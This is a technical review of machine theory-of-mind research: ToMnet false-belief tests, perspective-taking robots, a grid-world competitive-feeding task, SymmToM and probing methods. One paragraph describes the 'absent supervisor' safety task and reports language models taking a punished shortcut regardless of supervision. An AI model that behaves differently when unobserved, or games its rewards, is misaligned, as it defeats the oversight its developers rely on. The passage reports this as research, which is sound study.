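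### Moving an object out of an agent's sight

To create false beliefs, the researchers sometimes swapped the positions of the four objects when an agent reached the subgoal. An agent with a 5 by 5 window sees only the cells within two columns and two rows of it. If the swap happened entirely outside the window, it did not change the agent's next move, and an agent with memory could head back to where it had last seen its preferred object.

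Rabinowitz and colleagues then built a version of the standard false-belief test. They moved an agent along a fixed path, from a place where it could see its preferred object to the subgoal, where a swap might occur. By making the path longer, they could put the object's original location outside the agent's view. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability, *p*, that the agent would step back towards that location:

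reduction = (*p* without swap − *p* with swap) / *p* without swap

If *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the reduction is 75%. For the real agents, the reduction was large when the location was within two cells and zero when it was further away. ToMnet had the whole grid as input, including the swaps that the agents missed, but its predictions followed the same pattern. If it had treated the agents as knowing everything in its input, it would have predicted a large reduction at every distance.

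The researchers also looked at swaps in ordinary test mazes, without a fixed path. There, ToMnet predicted a weaker effect as distance increased, but no sharp drop at two cells. It still predicted some reaction to swaps that the agent could not have seen, so it had learned roughly how far these agents could see but not the exact limit.

In a harder version, the agents had windows of different sizes, and ToMnet had to infer each agent's range from its past behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with 9 by 9 windows would react to more distant swaps than agents with 3 by 3 windows. Its summaries of the agents clearly distinguished blind agents and those with 3 by 3 windows from the rest, but hardly separated 7 by 7 from 9 by 9. Agents with the two larger windows may behave too similarly for an observer to tell them apart, or for the difference to affect its predictions much.

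Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that ToMnet produced much the same results when its training included no swaps, since it could not then have memorised how agents respond to them. It probably learned from ordinary episodes in which limited sight also affected behaviour, such as when an agent walked past its preferred object because it could not see three cells away.

The agents in these experiments had no facing direction, and their visual fields were squares centred on them, with no mention of walls blocking the view. An observer could therefore do well by ignoring recent changes more than about two cells from the agent, without representing what the agent sees. Swaps behind a wall or behind the agent's back would have made that rule fail, but the experiments included neither.

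ToMnet was trained with supervision, using the agents' actual behaviour as the correct answers. In a further experiment, it also learned to predict where agents believed the objects were. The researchers trained the agents to report their beliefs and gave ToMnet those reports as the correct answers. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that real observers rarely have such direct access to others' beliefs. ToMnet also always had a full view of the grid, so it never had to work out another agent's view from a partial view of its own. It never acted and had no goal of its own that a wrong prediction could affect, whereas a subordinate chimpanzee that misjudges what its rival has seen may lose the food or get attacked.

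### A view blocked by an obstacle

Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, tested a case that ToMnet's square windows left out, in which an object blocks the view. Two green circles served as "food", and a small robot was programmed to go to the nearest one in its line of sight. A red obstacle could hide one of the circles from it. The observer, a neural network, received an overhead camera picture of the starting scene and produced a picture of the robot's whole path. Nobody told the network what the colours meant.

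When trained only on scenes where the robot could see the nearest food, the network was right in 97.3% of new scenes of that kind, but in only 56.8% of scenes where the obstacle hid the nearest food. After training on an equal mix of both, it scored 98.2% and 100%, respectively. When the researchers moved the obstacle from the nearer food to the farther one, the predicted path changed accordingly.

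This helps explain why ToMnet did not need swaps in training. Its agents' limited sight affected their behaviour in many ordinary episodes. By contrast, in scenes where the robot can always see the nearest food, "it goes to the nearest food" and "it goes to the nearest food it can see" lead to the same prediction, so the training data do not favour the second rule.

The robot was uninformed about the hidden food rather than misinformed, although Chen and colleagues call this a false-belief test. The network needed only the present scene, and it could succeed by learning how red and green shapes affect the robot's path. It still worked when object sizes changed but failed when the researchers shifted the colours by 60%. Like ToMnet, the observer saw the whole scene and took no action.

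### Robots playing hide and seek

In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the observer also acts on its predictions. Two small wheeled robots, a hider and a seeker, moved at the same speed around a square arena 1.2 metres wide with three obstacles. Each robot had an 86-degree field of view. The seeker followed a fixed program. It chased the hider when it saw it, and when it lost sight of the hider, it went to the hider's last seen position and then explored.

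The hider used two neural networks. The first took the hider's starting view, redrawn as a map from above, and a path the hider might follow. It predicted the seeker's view at a chosen later time, also as a map, including where the seeker would be. This required predicting both how the seeker would respond to the hider's movements and what the obstacles would block. It was trained on 1,000 recorded runs, with the seeker's actual view as the correct answer. The second network used the predicted view to predict whether the seeker would have caught the hider by then.

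Before moving, the hider considered 121 possible destinations. It planned a path to each one and checked every tenth step for a predicted capture. A path of 100 steps, or about 25 seconds, would get a risk score of 7 if capture was predicted from the fourth of its ten checks onwards, and 2 if capture was predicted only from the ninth. The hider then went to the farthest of the safest destinations.

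With the physical robots, the second network judged correctly whether the seeker would catch the hider 88.39% of the time. This is the accuracy of its predictions, not the share of games that the hider won. Chen and colleagues show examples of successful escapes but give no overall rate. They also compared different versions of the system on 1,000 new simulated cases:

| What the system used to predict capture | Accuracy |
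|---|---|
| The seeker's predicted view, with the hider's path drawn as images | 88.45% |
| The seeker's predicted view, with the hider's path given as numbers | 82.98% |
| The hider's own predicted view | 76.61% |
| The hider's starting view, path and final coordinates, with no predicted view | 76.40% |

Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when the hider predicted the seeker's view instead of its own. However, that hider also got more information in training, because the seeker's recorded views show where the seeker went. The improvement may come from predicting the seeker's movements rather than working out what it can see. Testing a version that predicted only the seeker's position would have separated the two explanations.

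To choose a destination, the system mainly needs to rank places correctly. For pairs of places at least three units apart, it ranked the safer one first about 75% of the time over 200 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still about 73% over 350 steps, although training had covered only 200.

The seeker's program never changed, so the hider may have learned that seeker's particular habits, which would not carry over to another opponent. The hider also made its decision at the start and did not revise it, so the experiment did not test whether it could keep track of what the seeker saw during a chase. The designers also decided in advance that the seeker's view would matter, since they trained one network to predict it and fed the prediction to the next. An agent trained only by reward would have to discover that a rival's view is worth predicting.

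## A grid-world task where reward depends on what a rival sees

An agent that learns only from reward has no reason to track a rival's view unless doing so increases its reward. Tracking the rival's view does increase reward in competitive feeding, and Aru and Vicente recommended the test partly for that reason in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018). Obtaining food is a clear goal for a network to optimise. With Aqeel Labash and others at the University of Tartu in Estonia, they turned the chimpanzee experiment of 2000 into a grid-world task and trained neural networks on it. Labash and colleagues described the work in a 2019 preprint and, after substantial changes, in a 2020 journal article.

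### The task

The task runs in the APES simulator, which starts each episode by putting a dominant agent and one piece of food in different, randomly chosen cells of a 5 by 5 area. The dominant faces north, south, east or west. The subordinate starts somewhere in the westernmost column of the grid, facing east. Both agents have a 180-degree field of view and a long visual range, and there are no walls, so the subordinate can see the dominant and the food when the episode begins.

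Only the subordinate acts. The dominant stays in its cell, facing the same way, and never takes the food. The subordinate gets 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. This penalty stands in for the punishment a real dominant would inflict. The subordinate also loses 0.1 points at every time step. The episode ends when the subordinate eats the food or after 100 steps.

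If the food is seven steps away and the dominant cannot see it, walking straight there earns 1,000 − 0.7 = 999.3 points. If the dominant can see it, the same walk earns −1,000.7, and the subordinate does best by staying off that cell for 100 steps and losing 10 points. Since neither the dominant nor the food moves, the right choice is the same throughout the episode.

With four facing directions and no walls, the visibility rule *f* · *v* ≥ 0 reduces to comparing one coordinate. A dominant that faces north sees the food if the food's row is at least as far north as the dominant's, whatever their columns. If it faces east, only the columns matter. The subordinate therefore has to use the dominant's facing direction to pick the comparison, then compare the dominant's position with the food's.

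The preprint included two easier versions, which show how the problem grows:

| What varies between episodes | Possible starts |
|---|---|
| The subordinate's row and the dominant's facing direction | 11 × 4 = 44 |
| The same, plus the food's position | 11 × 4 × 24 = 1,056 |
| The same, plus the dominant's position | 11 × 4 × 24 × 25 = 26,400 |

In the easiest version, the food was safe whenever the dominant faced north or west, so a subordinate could succeed by learning those two directions. The journal article used only the hardest version. It reports 26,400 starts for agents with egocentric vision, on an 11 by 11 grid, and 32,100 for agents with allocentric vision, on a 13 by 13 grid. Thirteen starting rows should give 25 × 24 × 4 × 13 = 31,200, so 32,100 is probably a misprint with two digits swapped.

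### The network and its training

At each step, the subordinate's network receives several maps of the grid, each made of ones and zeros. One map has a 1 in the dominant's cell and another has a 1 in the food's cell. With allocentric encoding, a third map marks the subordinate's own cell. The maps contain only what the subordinate can see at that moment, so a 0 could mean that a cell is empty or that it is out of view. To tell these apart, the network also receives an observability mask, a map with a 1 in every cell the subordinate can see and a 0 elsewhere. The network receives the dominant's facing direction separately, as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0.

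The maps first go through a convolutional layer, which slides six 3-by-3 filters across them and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The network then adds the facing direction and passes everything through two layers of 32 units, which can combine information from distant parts of the grid. An LSTM layer with 128 cells then lets the subordinate remember what it can no longer see. The subordinate often loses sight of things because each move also turns it to face the way it is going.

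From the LSTM's output, the network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the subordinate can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and makes the best choices afterwards. Labash and colleagues used a dueling network, which builds this estimate from two parts:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + [*A*(*s*, *a*) − max *A*(*s*, *a*′)]

*V*(*s*) is the value of the situation and *A*(*s*, *a*) is the advantage of an action. The maximum is over all available actions *a*′, which are four moves and staying put. The bracket is zero for the best action and negative for the others, so *V*(*s*) is the situation's value to a subordinate that takes the best action.

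If unseen food lies five steps straight ahead, *V* should be 999.5, ignoring any discount for later rewards. Moving forward has a bracket of 0, staying put has −0.1, and stepping away has −0.2, because it wastes two steps. If the dominant had been facing the food at the start of the episode, *V* would drop to −10. So until the subordinate is next to the food, actions differ in value by only tenths of a point, while what the dominant sees changes *V* by about 1,000. Estimating the two parts separately lets the network learn how good a situation is without first learning what every action does in it.

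After each action, the training target for *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward just received plus the highest *Q* in the next situation. The effect of the 1,000 points therefore spreads backwards, from the cells next to the food to cells further away. A second copy of the network supplies the estimates for the next situation, so that the targets do not jump about as the first copy learns. Its weights θ⁻ slowly follow the first copy's weights θ:

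θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

The example training command in *APES PT*, the experiment's published code, sets τ to 0.001, so each update moves the second copy a thousandth of the way towards the first.

Training lasted 20 million steps. The subordinate chose every action at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 10% over the first 15 million steps. If each training step is one move in the grid, the limit of 100 steps per episode means the subordinate went through at least 200,000 episodes, or more than seven for each possible start.

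### How often the dominant sees the food

An agent that always does the same thing gets a perfect score on one kind of trial, so its overall score depends on how often the dominant sees the food. There are 25 × 24 = 600 ways to place the dominant and the food. The food is north of the dominant's row in 250 of them, south of it in 250, and in the same row in 100. A dominant facing north therefore sees the food in 350 cases (58%) if its field of view includes its own row, and in 250 (42%) if it does not. The proportions are the same for the other three directions.

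The egocentric maps are 21 cells wide and 11 deep, which suggests that the agent's field of view includes its own row. An agent at the southern edge of an 11 by 11 grid, facing north, has ten rows in front of it, so the map's eleventh row is useful only if the agent can see to its sides.

On that assumption, four simple policies would earn the following average rewards. These leave out the penalty for walking to the food, which is about one point.

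| Policy | Unseen food taken | Seen food avoided | All trials correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approach | 100% | 0% | 42% | −167 |
| Never approach | 0% | 100% | 58% | −10 |
| Ignore the dominant's position | 70% | 81% | 77% | 177 |
| Always judge the dominant's view correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 411 |

If the dominant's own row does not count, always approaching earns an average of 167 points instead of losing points. This assumption therefore determines whether an agent that ignores the dominant scores higher by eating everything or nothing.

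The third policy uses the dominant's facing direction and the food's position. Suppose the dominant faces north. Food in the southernmost row is visible from only 4 of the 24 cells where the dominant could be, and food in the next four rows up is visible from 9, 14, 19 and 24. An agent that approaches food in the two southern rows and avoids it in the other three makes the right choice in 20 + 15 + 14 + 19 + 24 = 92 of 120 cases, or 77%. An agent that used the dominant's position instead of the food's could do equally well.

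Neither the dominant's facing direction alone nor the positions of the dominant and the food alone improves on always guessing "seen", which is right 58% of the time. The food is equally likely to be in view whichever way the dominant faces. If the food is in the dominant's row or column, three of the four directions bring it into view, and otherwise two do, so "seen" is at least as likely as "unseen" for any pair of positions.

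### What the best agent did

Labash and colleagues tested their trained agents on every possible start. The best agent, which used egocentric encoding for both its vision and its movements, took the food in 93.38% of the trials where the dominant could not see it and avoided it in 99.3% of the trials where the dominant could. Overall, it chose correctly in about 97% of trials if the dominant's own row counts as visible to it, or about 96% if not. No policy that ignores one of the two positions or the facing direction can exceed 77%, so this agent's choices must have depended on all three.

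The scores in the preprint were much less convincing. In 1,000 test episodes, its best agent took 75% of the food hidden from the dominant and avoided 90% of the food the dominant could see. An agent that ignored where the dominant stood could have scored 70% and 81%.

The best agent's 93.38% score for taking safe food is harder to achieve than its score for avoiding food the dominant can see. To take the food, the subordinate has to judge that it is safe and then find its way to it. To avoid the food, it only has to stay off one cell, so an agent that stands still, gets lost or walks in circles also gets a perfect avoidance score. In the preprint, Labash and colleagues saw agents repeating the same moves in loops at one stage of training. If the dominant's own row counts as visible, the best agent left about 730 pieces of safe food uneaten across the 26,400 starts and ate about 110 pieces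 that the dominant could see.

The agent was tested on starting arrangements that training also drew from, so the scores do not measure how well it would do in a new arrangement. A separate supervised test held back a fifth of the starting arrangements, but it tested only the visibility judgement, in networks that never had to reach the food.

The reward in this task trains the subordinate to act differently when the dominant is not watching the food. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) set a task in which the agent should instead act the same whether or not it is supervised. The agent can reach its goal by a short path over a punishment tile or by a longer path around it. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only in those episodes. A hidden score, which reflects what the designers want, deducts the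 30 points every time. In the version described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an unsupervised agent earns 47 points for the short path and 41 for the long one, but the hidden score for the short path is 17. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the task to four language models without explaining the rewards, and all four preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. The task does not require perspective-taking, because the agent's observation includes whether the supervisor is present.

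### What the task leaves out

In the chimpanzee experiments, a barrier hid the food from the dominant. Labash and colleagues used no barriers, so the food is hidden only when it is behind the dominant. Directional orienting therefore gives the same answers as perspective-taking, and the task cannot show which of the two the best agent learned. The task also has only one piece of food, so the subordinate decides whether to eat it, whereas the chimpanzees in the main test of 2000 could choose between two pieces.

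A subordinate chimpanzee has to fear a dominant that has seen the food because of what the dominant will do next. In the grid, the dominant does nothing, and the subordinate is rewarded or penalised according to whether the food is in the dominant's view. Labash and colleagues contrast their agent with ToMnet because theirs acts on a partial view and learns by trial and error. But whenever the agent eats, the sign of the reward shows whether the dominant could see the food. The main difference from supervised learning is that the agent must reach the food to receive this label.

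An earlier version of the task, in the master's thesis *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Solve Perspective-Taking Task* (Labash, 2017), had both a wall and an active rival. The dominant agent searched for the food and took the shortest path to it once it was in view. The subordinate lost 100 points each time it came too close to the dominant, within one step in some experiments and two in others. What the dominant saw therefore affected the subordinate through the dominant's behavior, as it does for chimpanzees. The best networks, which had no memory layer, got the food in about 40% of episodes.

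Labash then tested 614 networks on 12 arranged scenes in which the dominant stood still, and 11 networks passed. This is weak evidence of perspective-taking, because he selected the successful networks using the same scenes he reports as their test. The one he examined most closely also walked in loops in several scenes, including some where it was right not to take the food. And since the punishment depended on distance, a network could have learned to avoid food near the dominant without considering what the dominant could see. One of his ideas for future work was to punish the subordinate for eating food in the dominant's field of view, and the later task uses this reward. The change removed distance as a cue. The later task also dropped the wall and the moving rival.

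Labash and colleagues claimed less in the journal article than in the preprint about what their agents had learned. In the preprint, they wrote that the agents had mastered Level 1 perspective-taking. In the article, they wrote that the agents had mastered tasks used to test for it in chimpanzees, but used simpler cues and probably did not reconstruct the dominant's view. The agents did not need to reconstruct it, because only one fact about that view affected the reward. *Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the earlier work, argued more generally that shortcuts can explain many of the findings on theory of mind in deep learning.

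In both versions of the paper, Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective-taking, defined as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training". They point out that children and chimpanzees solve Level 1 tasks without training on them. The label describes how an agent learned the behavior but not the mechanism behind it, so a level 0 agent might use the same line-of-sight check as a chimpanzee, or a rule that works only on this grid.

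Chimpanzees also have years of experience with rivals, but unlike the Level 0 agent, they have no experience of the test itself. To reach Level 1 on this definition, an agent would have to learn about sight in other situations and then choose correctly in competitive feeding without extensive training on it.

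## Separating the visibility judgement from memory and navigation

A subordinate that leaves safe food uneaten in the grid-world task may have misjudged what the dominant could see, forgotten its judgement or failed to find its way to the food. Researchers can separate these possibilities by testing the judgement alone, supplying the correct judgement and testing everything else, removing an input from a trained agent, or looking for the judgement inside the network.

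### Training the judgement on its own

Labash and colleagues removed memory and movement from the task. They took the network they used for the reward-learning agents, cut out its LSTM layer, and trained it with supervision to judge whether the dominant sees the food at the first moment of each episode. They held back 20% of the starts for testing and averaged the results over 20 networks with different random initial weights.

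With allocentric input, the network was right more than 90% of the time after four epochs (passes through the training data) and almost always right after 20. With egocentric input, it reached only about 83% after 20 epochs, not far above 77%, the best possible score for a network that ignores where the dominant stands.

The likely reason is that the answer depends on where the dominant and the food are, not on where the subordinate is. On the allocentric map, the food always appears in the same 25 cells. On the egocentric map, this 5 by 5 area shifts sideways with the subordinate's starting row, so the food can appear in 15 × 5 = 75 cells. The network has to learn the same comparison in three times as many places from a similar number of examples. Rotation doesn't contribute, because the subordinate always starts facing east.

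The allocentric test was also easier than it looks. There are 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements of the dominant, the food and the dominant's facing direction. Each appears in the data 13 times, once for every row where the subordinate can start, and the answer is the same each time. If the split was random, the training data contained about ten of the 13 copies of a typical arrangement, and almost no arrangement in the test was new. A network could then have scored close to 100% by memorising 2,400 answers, without learning to compare rows and columns. The sideways shift makes memorising harder with egocentric input, so some of the allocentric advantage may come from easier memorising.

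The 83% reflects how fast the egocentric network learned rather than a limit on what it could learn. The best reward-trained agent also had egocentric vision, and it chose correctly in about 97% of trials after much longer training.

### Why the order reversed when agents had to move

Labash and colleagues then used rewards to train agents on the full task, with every combination of egocentric and allocentric vision and actions. Agents with egocentric actions could move forward, backward, left or right, while those with allocentric actions could move north, south, east or west. Both kinds could also stay put. Over seven training runs for each combination, only the agents with both egocentric vision and egocentric actions learned quickly and came close to the highest possible reward.

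Suppose the food is two cells straight ahead of the subordinate. With egocentric vision and egocentric actions, the right move is forward, whichever way the subordinate is facing. With egocentric vision and allocentric actions, the right move is "east" when it faces east and "north" when it faces north, even though the view is the same. Egocentric input does not include the subordinate's heading. The network could work out the heading, since the subordinate starts facing east and each move turns it to face the way it went. But it would have to keep the heading in memory, and its input does not list its past moves.

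A subordinate with allocentric vision and allocentric actions does not need its heading to choose a step. If the food is in a column further east, it should go east. However, it has to compare the food's cell with its own, which can be anywhere on a 13 by 13 grid. Egocentric vision makes this comparison unnecessary, because the food's place on the map is already its position relative to the subordinate. With allocentric vision and egocentric actions, the subordinate has to make the comparison and then use its heading to convert "the food is to the east" into "the food is to my left".

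| Vision | Actions | What a step towards the food requires | Unseen food taken | Seen food avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Egocentric | The food's place in the view | 93.38% | 99.3% |
| Allocentric | Allocentric | The food's cell and the agent's own cell | 78.49% | 95.89% |
| Allocentric | Egocentric | Both cells and the agent's heading | Similar to the row above | Similar to the row above |
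| Egocentric | Allocentric | The food's place in the view and the agent's heading, which the input omits | 32.59% | Not reported |

Labash and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they write that all agents with allocentric vision need to take their heading into account. That need cannot explain why the fully allocentric agent did worse than the fully egocentric one. The extra comparison between cells is a more plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it separately.

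They point out that the supervised test alone would have led them to conclude that allocentric input is best for perspective-taking, while the full task alone would have suggested the opposite. Both conclusions would be too general, because the food was always in view at the start of an episode. They compare the task to walking towards a building already in sight, where a map only complicates things. In a larger space with walls, an allocentric map might help with navigation too.

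### What the errors show

The fully allocentric agent took 78.49% of the food that the dominant could not see and avoided 95.89% of the food that the dominant could see. A motionless agent would avoid all the seen food but take none of the unseen food, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, would be only 50%. The fully egocentric agent scores 96.3% and the fully allocentric agent 87.2%. The agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions took 32.59% of the unseen food, so it would score only 66.3% even if it avoided all the seen food. The preprint lists the 32.59% under the fully allocentric agent, but the same paragraph has already listed 78.49% for that agent, so the journal's version is almost certainly right.

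The two rates also allow a rough estimate of how much each agent's errors come from judging and how much from moving. Suppose an agent judges the dominant's view correctly with probability *j* on both kinds of trial, and reaches the food with probability *r* whenever it decides to go. Then

unseen food taken = *j* × *r*

seen food taken = (1 − *j*) × *r*

The two add up to *r*. For the fully allocentric agent, *r* is 0.785 + 0.041 = 0.826 and *j* is 0.785 / 0.826 = 0.95. For the fully egocentric agent, *r* is 0.94 and *j* is 0.99. On these assumptions, the agents differ by about 4 percentage points in judgement (*j*) and about 11 in reaching the food (*r*), so most of the gap comes from movement.

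Two unknowns can fit almost any pair of rates, so the fit does not confirm the assumptions. An agent that stayed away from food whenever it was unsure would produce a similar pattern. But the rewards give an agent little reason to be so cautious. If the food is unseen with probability *p*, going for it scores 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) on average, ignoring the penalty for walking, while staying away scores −10. Going is better whenever *p* is above 0.495, so an agent that had learned the rewards well would take the food at roughly even odds or better of its being unseen.

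### Supplying the correct answer

Another way to find the difficult part of a task is to give agents the answer they would otherwise have to infer. If they then do much better, the inference was limiting their performance, but if they still do badly, the problem is somewhere else. Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, made this comparison in a grid world called SymmToM. The task there concerns what other agents have heard rather than what they see, but the method would work equally well for sight.

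Three or four agents move around a grid and exchange pieces of information. They can see the whole grid but can hear only agents in neighbouring cells. On each turn, an agent can move and speak one piece that it knows. It earns a point for each new piece it hears and for each listener who didn't already know the piece it spoke. Once it has every piece, it can step on its recharge base to earn a large reward. Doing so erases everything it has learned from others, which gives it a reason to start again. Knowing what the others know helps an agent choose what to say and whom to approach, but it may see two others standing side by side without hearing what they tell each other.

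Sclar and colleagues compared agents with no memory, agents with an LSTM, and agents that keep an explicit table of who knows what. They wrote most of the rules for updating this table. When an agent speaks, it marks the piece of information as known to everyone in range. When it hears another agent speak, it marks the piece as known to that speaker's other neighbours. For conversations it could not hear, one version of the agent assumes that no information was shared, another assumes that each speaker chose the most rewarding piece, and a third learns to estimate the probabilities. Oracle agents received the true table at every turn. For comparison, Sclar and colleagues also wrote a fixed routine in which agents go to the centre, cycle through sharing all the pieces they know, and visit their base when they have every piece.

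The average rewards per agent in four of the twelve settings were:

| Agents | Grid | Pieces | No memory | LSTM | Best agent with its own table | True table | Fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 × 6 | 3 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| 4 | 6 × 6 | 4 | 34 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 12 × 12 | 6 | 33 | 24 | 61 | 40 | 58 |
| 4 | 12 × 12 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 33 | 99 |

With four agents on a small grid, the true table raised the reward from 40 to 70, the clearest sign that working out what others know was limiting performance. With three agents and three pieces, the true table made almost no difference. In the largest setting, agents with the true table earned only a third as much as agents following the fixed routine, so their main problem was deciding where to go and what to say. With three agents on the large grid, agents that estimated the table beat those that received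 it, although their results varied widely between training runs.

On average, the oracle agents earned 127% more than the agents without memory, and Sclar and colleagues take this as confirmation that both memory and theory of mind are vital in SymmToM. But agents without memory cannot keep track of which pieces they know, so remembering their own knowledge could account for much of this difference. The fixed routine, which also keeps no record of what other agents know, earned 92% more than the oracle agents on average when there were more pieces than agents. Agents that all follow this routine can therefore do very well in SymmToM without modelling each other.

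The oracle agents also help in judging SymmToM's special test scenes. In one scene, an agent must go one way if it remembers hearing a certain piece and the other way if it does not. On the small grid, the oracle agents failed every time even though they had the information, so failure in this scene is not evidence that an agent lacks it. Another scene is meant to test whether an agent can reason about what a second agent thinks about a third. The oracle agents passed 76% of the time, but agents with no memory passed 74% of the time, so passing is not evidence of such reasoning. Sclar and colleagues suggest that watching the other agent move may have given enough guidance.

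The equivalent for competitive feeding would be one extra input that is 1 when the dominant sees the food and 0 when it does not. If the agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions still took only a third of the safe food with this input, difficulty judging visibility could not explain its poor performance. Labash and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Blanking a signal after training

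An extra input can help an agent by improving its training or by supplying information that the trained agent uses as it acts. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) separated these effects by blanking an input after training. Their agents infer where an opponent is going, not what it sees, so the results are not evidence of perspective-taking. The method is still useful here because any signal about a rival's view could help in either way.

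Two agents compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid. Each can see only 2 or 5 cells in any direction, and not through walls. One part of the learning agent uses its recent observations to produce a heatmap of the probability that each cell is the opponent's next destination. After each practice game, the system uses the food the opponent actually took as the correct answer. The agent's main network receives the heatmap as an extra map. A baseline agent has the same main network without the heatmap.

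Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros after training. The table gives the average amount of food collected against the opponent from training, on a sparse map with seven pieces and a dense map with five. Three-step learning uses the next three rewards in each update instead of one, which passes information about distant food back faster and makes training easier.

| Map | Learning | Range of sight | Baseline agent | With heatmap | Heatmap blanked |
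|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Three-step | 2 cells | 2.69 | 3.33 | 2.23 |
| Sparse | Three-step | 5 cells | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.02 |
| Sparse | One-step | 5 cells | 1.67 | 3.17 | 2.50 |
| Dense | One-step | 2 cells | 1.61 | 2.18 | 2.13 |

In the first row, blanking the heatmap left the agent worse than the baseline, so the agent relied on the heatmap during play. It relied on the heatmap less when it could see further, where blanking reduced the food it collected by 0.48 pieces instead of 1.10. In the last row, blanking made almost no difference, and the agent still collected about half a piece more than the baseline. There, the heatmap module had mainly helped by preventing training from going wrong. Comparing only the agents with and without the heatmap would have shown similar advantages in the first and last rows, 0.64 and 0.57 pieces, and could have led to the wrong conclusion that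 both agents were predicting the opponent during play.

Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the network never received all-zero heatmaps in training, since a real heatmap always adds up to 1. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Replacing the heatmap with a real one from another game would be a cleaner test, because the input would look normal but be wrong. They also used only three training runs for most settings, and several of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs.

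Removing an input before training instead tests whether agents can learn the task without it. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to pick the same one of five cards without having trained together. Each received a map of which parts of the scene its partner's network was weighting most, and pairs succeeded 82% of the time. Agents trained without the map succeeded only at the level of chance. This shows that agents could not learn to coordinate without the map, but the map already shows them their partner's focus of attention, so they never have to infer it.

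### Reading the judgement from inside the network

Labash and colleagues also looked for the visibility judgement inside their reward-trained agents. They trained a linear probe on each layer, from the raw input to the final action values, to predict whether the dominant saw the food. The probes predicted this reliably in three of the four kinds of agent. Accuracy rose through the layers, peaked around the LSTM and fell slightly towards the output.

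A rise of this kind does not mean that later layers hold more information, since everything they hold comes from the input. It means that the network has rearranged the information so that a simple classifier can read it. Even the raw input gives a linear probe something to work with. At the start of an episode, a probe can score the food's row minus the dominant's row, which gives the right answer whenever the dominant faces north. For the other three directions it can always give the more common answer, which is right 58% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then

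(100% + 58% + 58% + 58%) / 4 ≈ 69%

So a probe that scores 69% on some layer does not necessarily show that the network computed anything. Labash and colleagues were right to probe the raw input as well, because a later layer's score is informative only when compared with the input's score.

Probes are usually kept linear for a related reason. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) explains that a more powerful probe may learn to compute the answer itself. The supervised network of Labash and colleagues is in effect such a probe, applied to the raw input. With allocentric maps it answers almost perfectly, although the raw input contains no visibility judgement.

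A probe's success near the output is also weak evidence, because it follows from good behaviour. At the start of an episode, a well-trained agent's highest action value should be close to 1,000 if the food is safe and close to −10 if it is not, so checking whether that value is above 500 would reveal the judgement. The probes are more informative in agents that behave badly. They succeeded in three of the four kinds of agent, so at least two of the three worse-performing kinds carried a readable judgement. This fits the estimate, based on error rates, that the fully allocentric agent judged visibility better than it navigated.

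The agent's own behaviour can also make a probe look better than it should. If an agent has already turned away from dangerous food, the probe may detect the turn rather than the reason for it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained networks by reward to track the hidden state of small machines, and compared probes on the agents' own play and on random play. For ten of the machines, the probe overstated how well the network tracked the state only because the agent's own play covered some states much more than others.

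#### Why readable information may go unused

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the language model Llama-2-7B uses the information that probes read from its internal activity. They trained probes to read the birth years of named people. Each probe finds a direction in the activity along which people born later have higher values. To test whether the model uses this direction, they replaced one person's value along it with another's and checked whether the model's prediction moved towards the second person's decade of birth.

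The ordinary probe decoded birth years most accurately, with an error of 0.07. But swapping values along its direction left the prediction error at 13.7, the same as without a swap, so the model hardly uses that direction. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights decoded less accurately, with an error of 0.25, but swaps along its direction cut the prediction error to 7.1.

The cause lies in how such probes set their weights. For each independent direction in the network's activity, the weight is

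*w* = covariance with the target / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 2 and covariance 1. Its weight is 0.5. Another direction barely varies, with variance 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.001 that may be pure accident. Its weight is 10, so it dominates the probe. If *λ*/*n* is 0.1, the weights become 0.48 and 0.01, and the direction the network uses dominates instead.

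The same problem could affect the probes of Labash and colleagues, who used linear discriminant analysis. With only two classes, ordinary linear discriminant analysis finds the same direction as the ordinary probe, and they mention no penalty. It is not known whether the problem arises in a network as small as theirs. Similar failures have been found in networks that model other agents. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studied transformers that predict processes with several interacting parts, found that probes sometimes fit directions that correlate with a belief but have little effect on the output. Its tests of whether the network uses the directions succeeded only when the directions were found by a different procedure.

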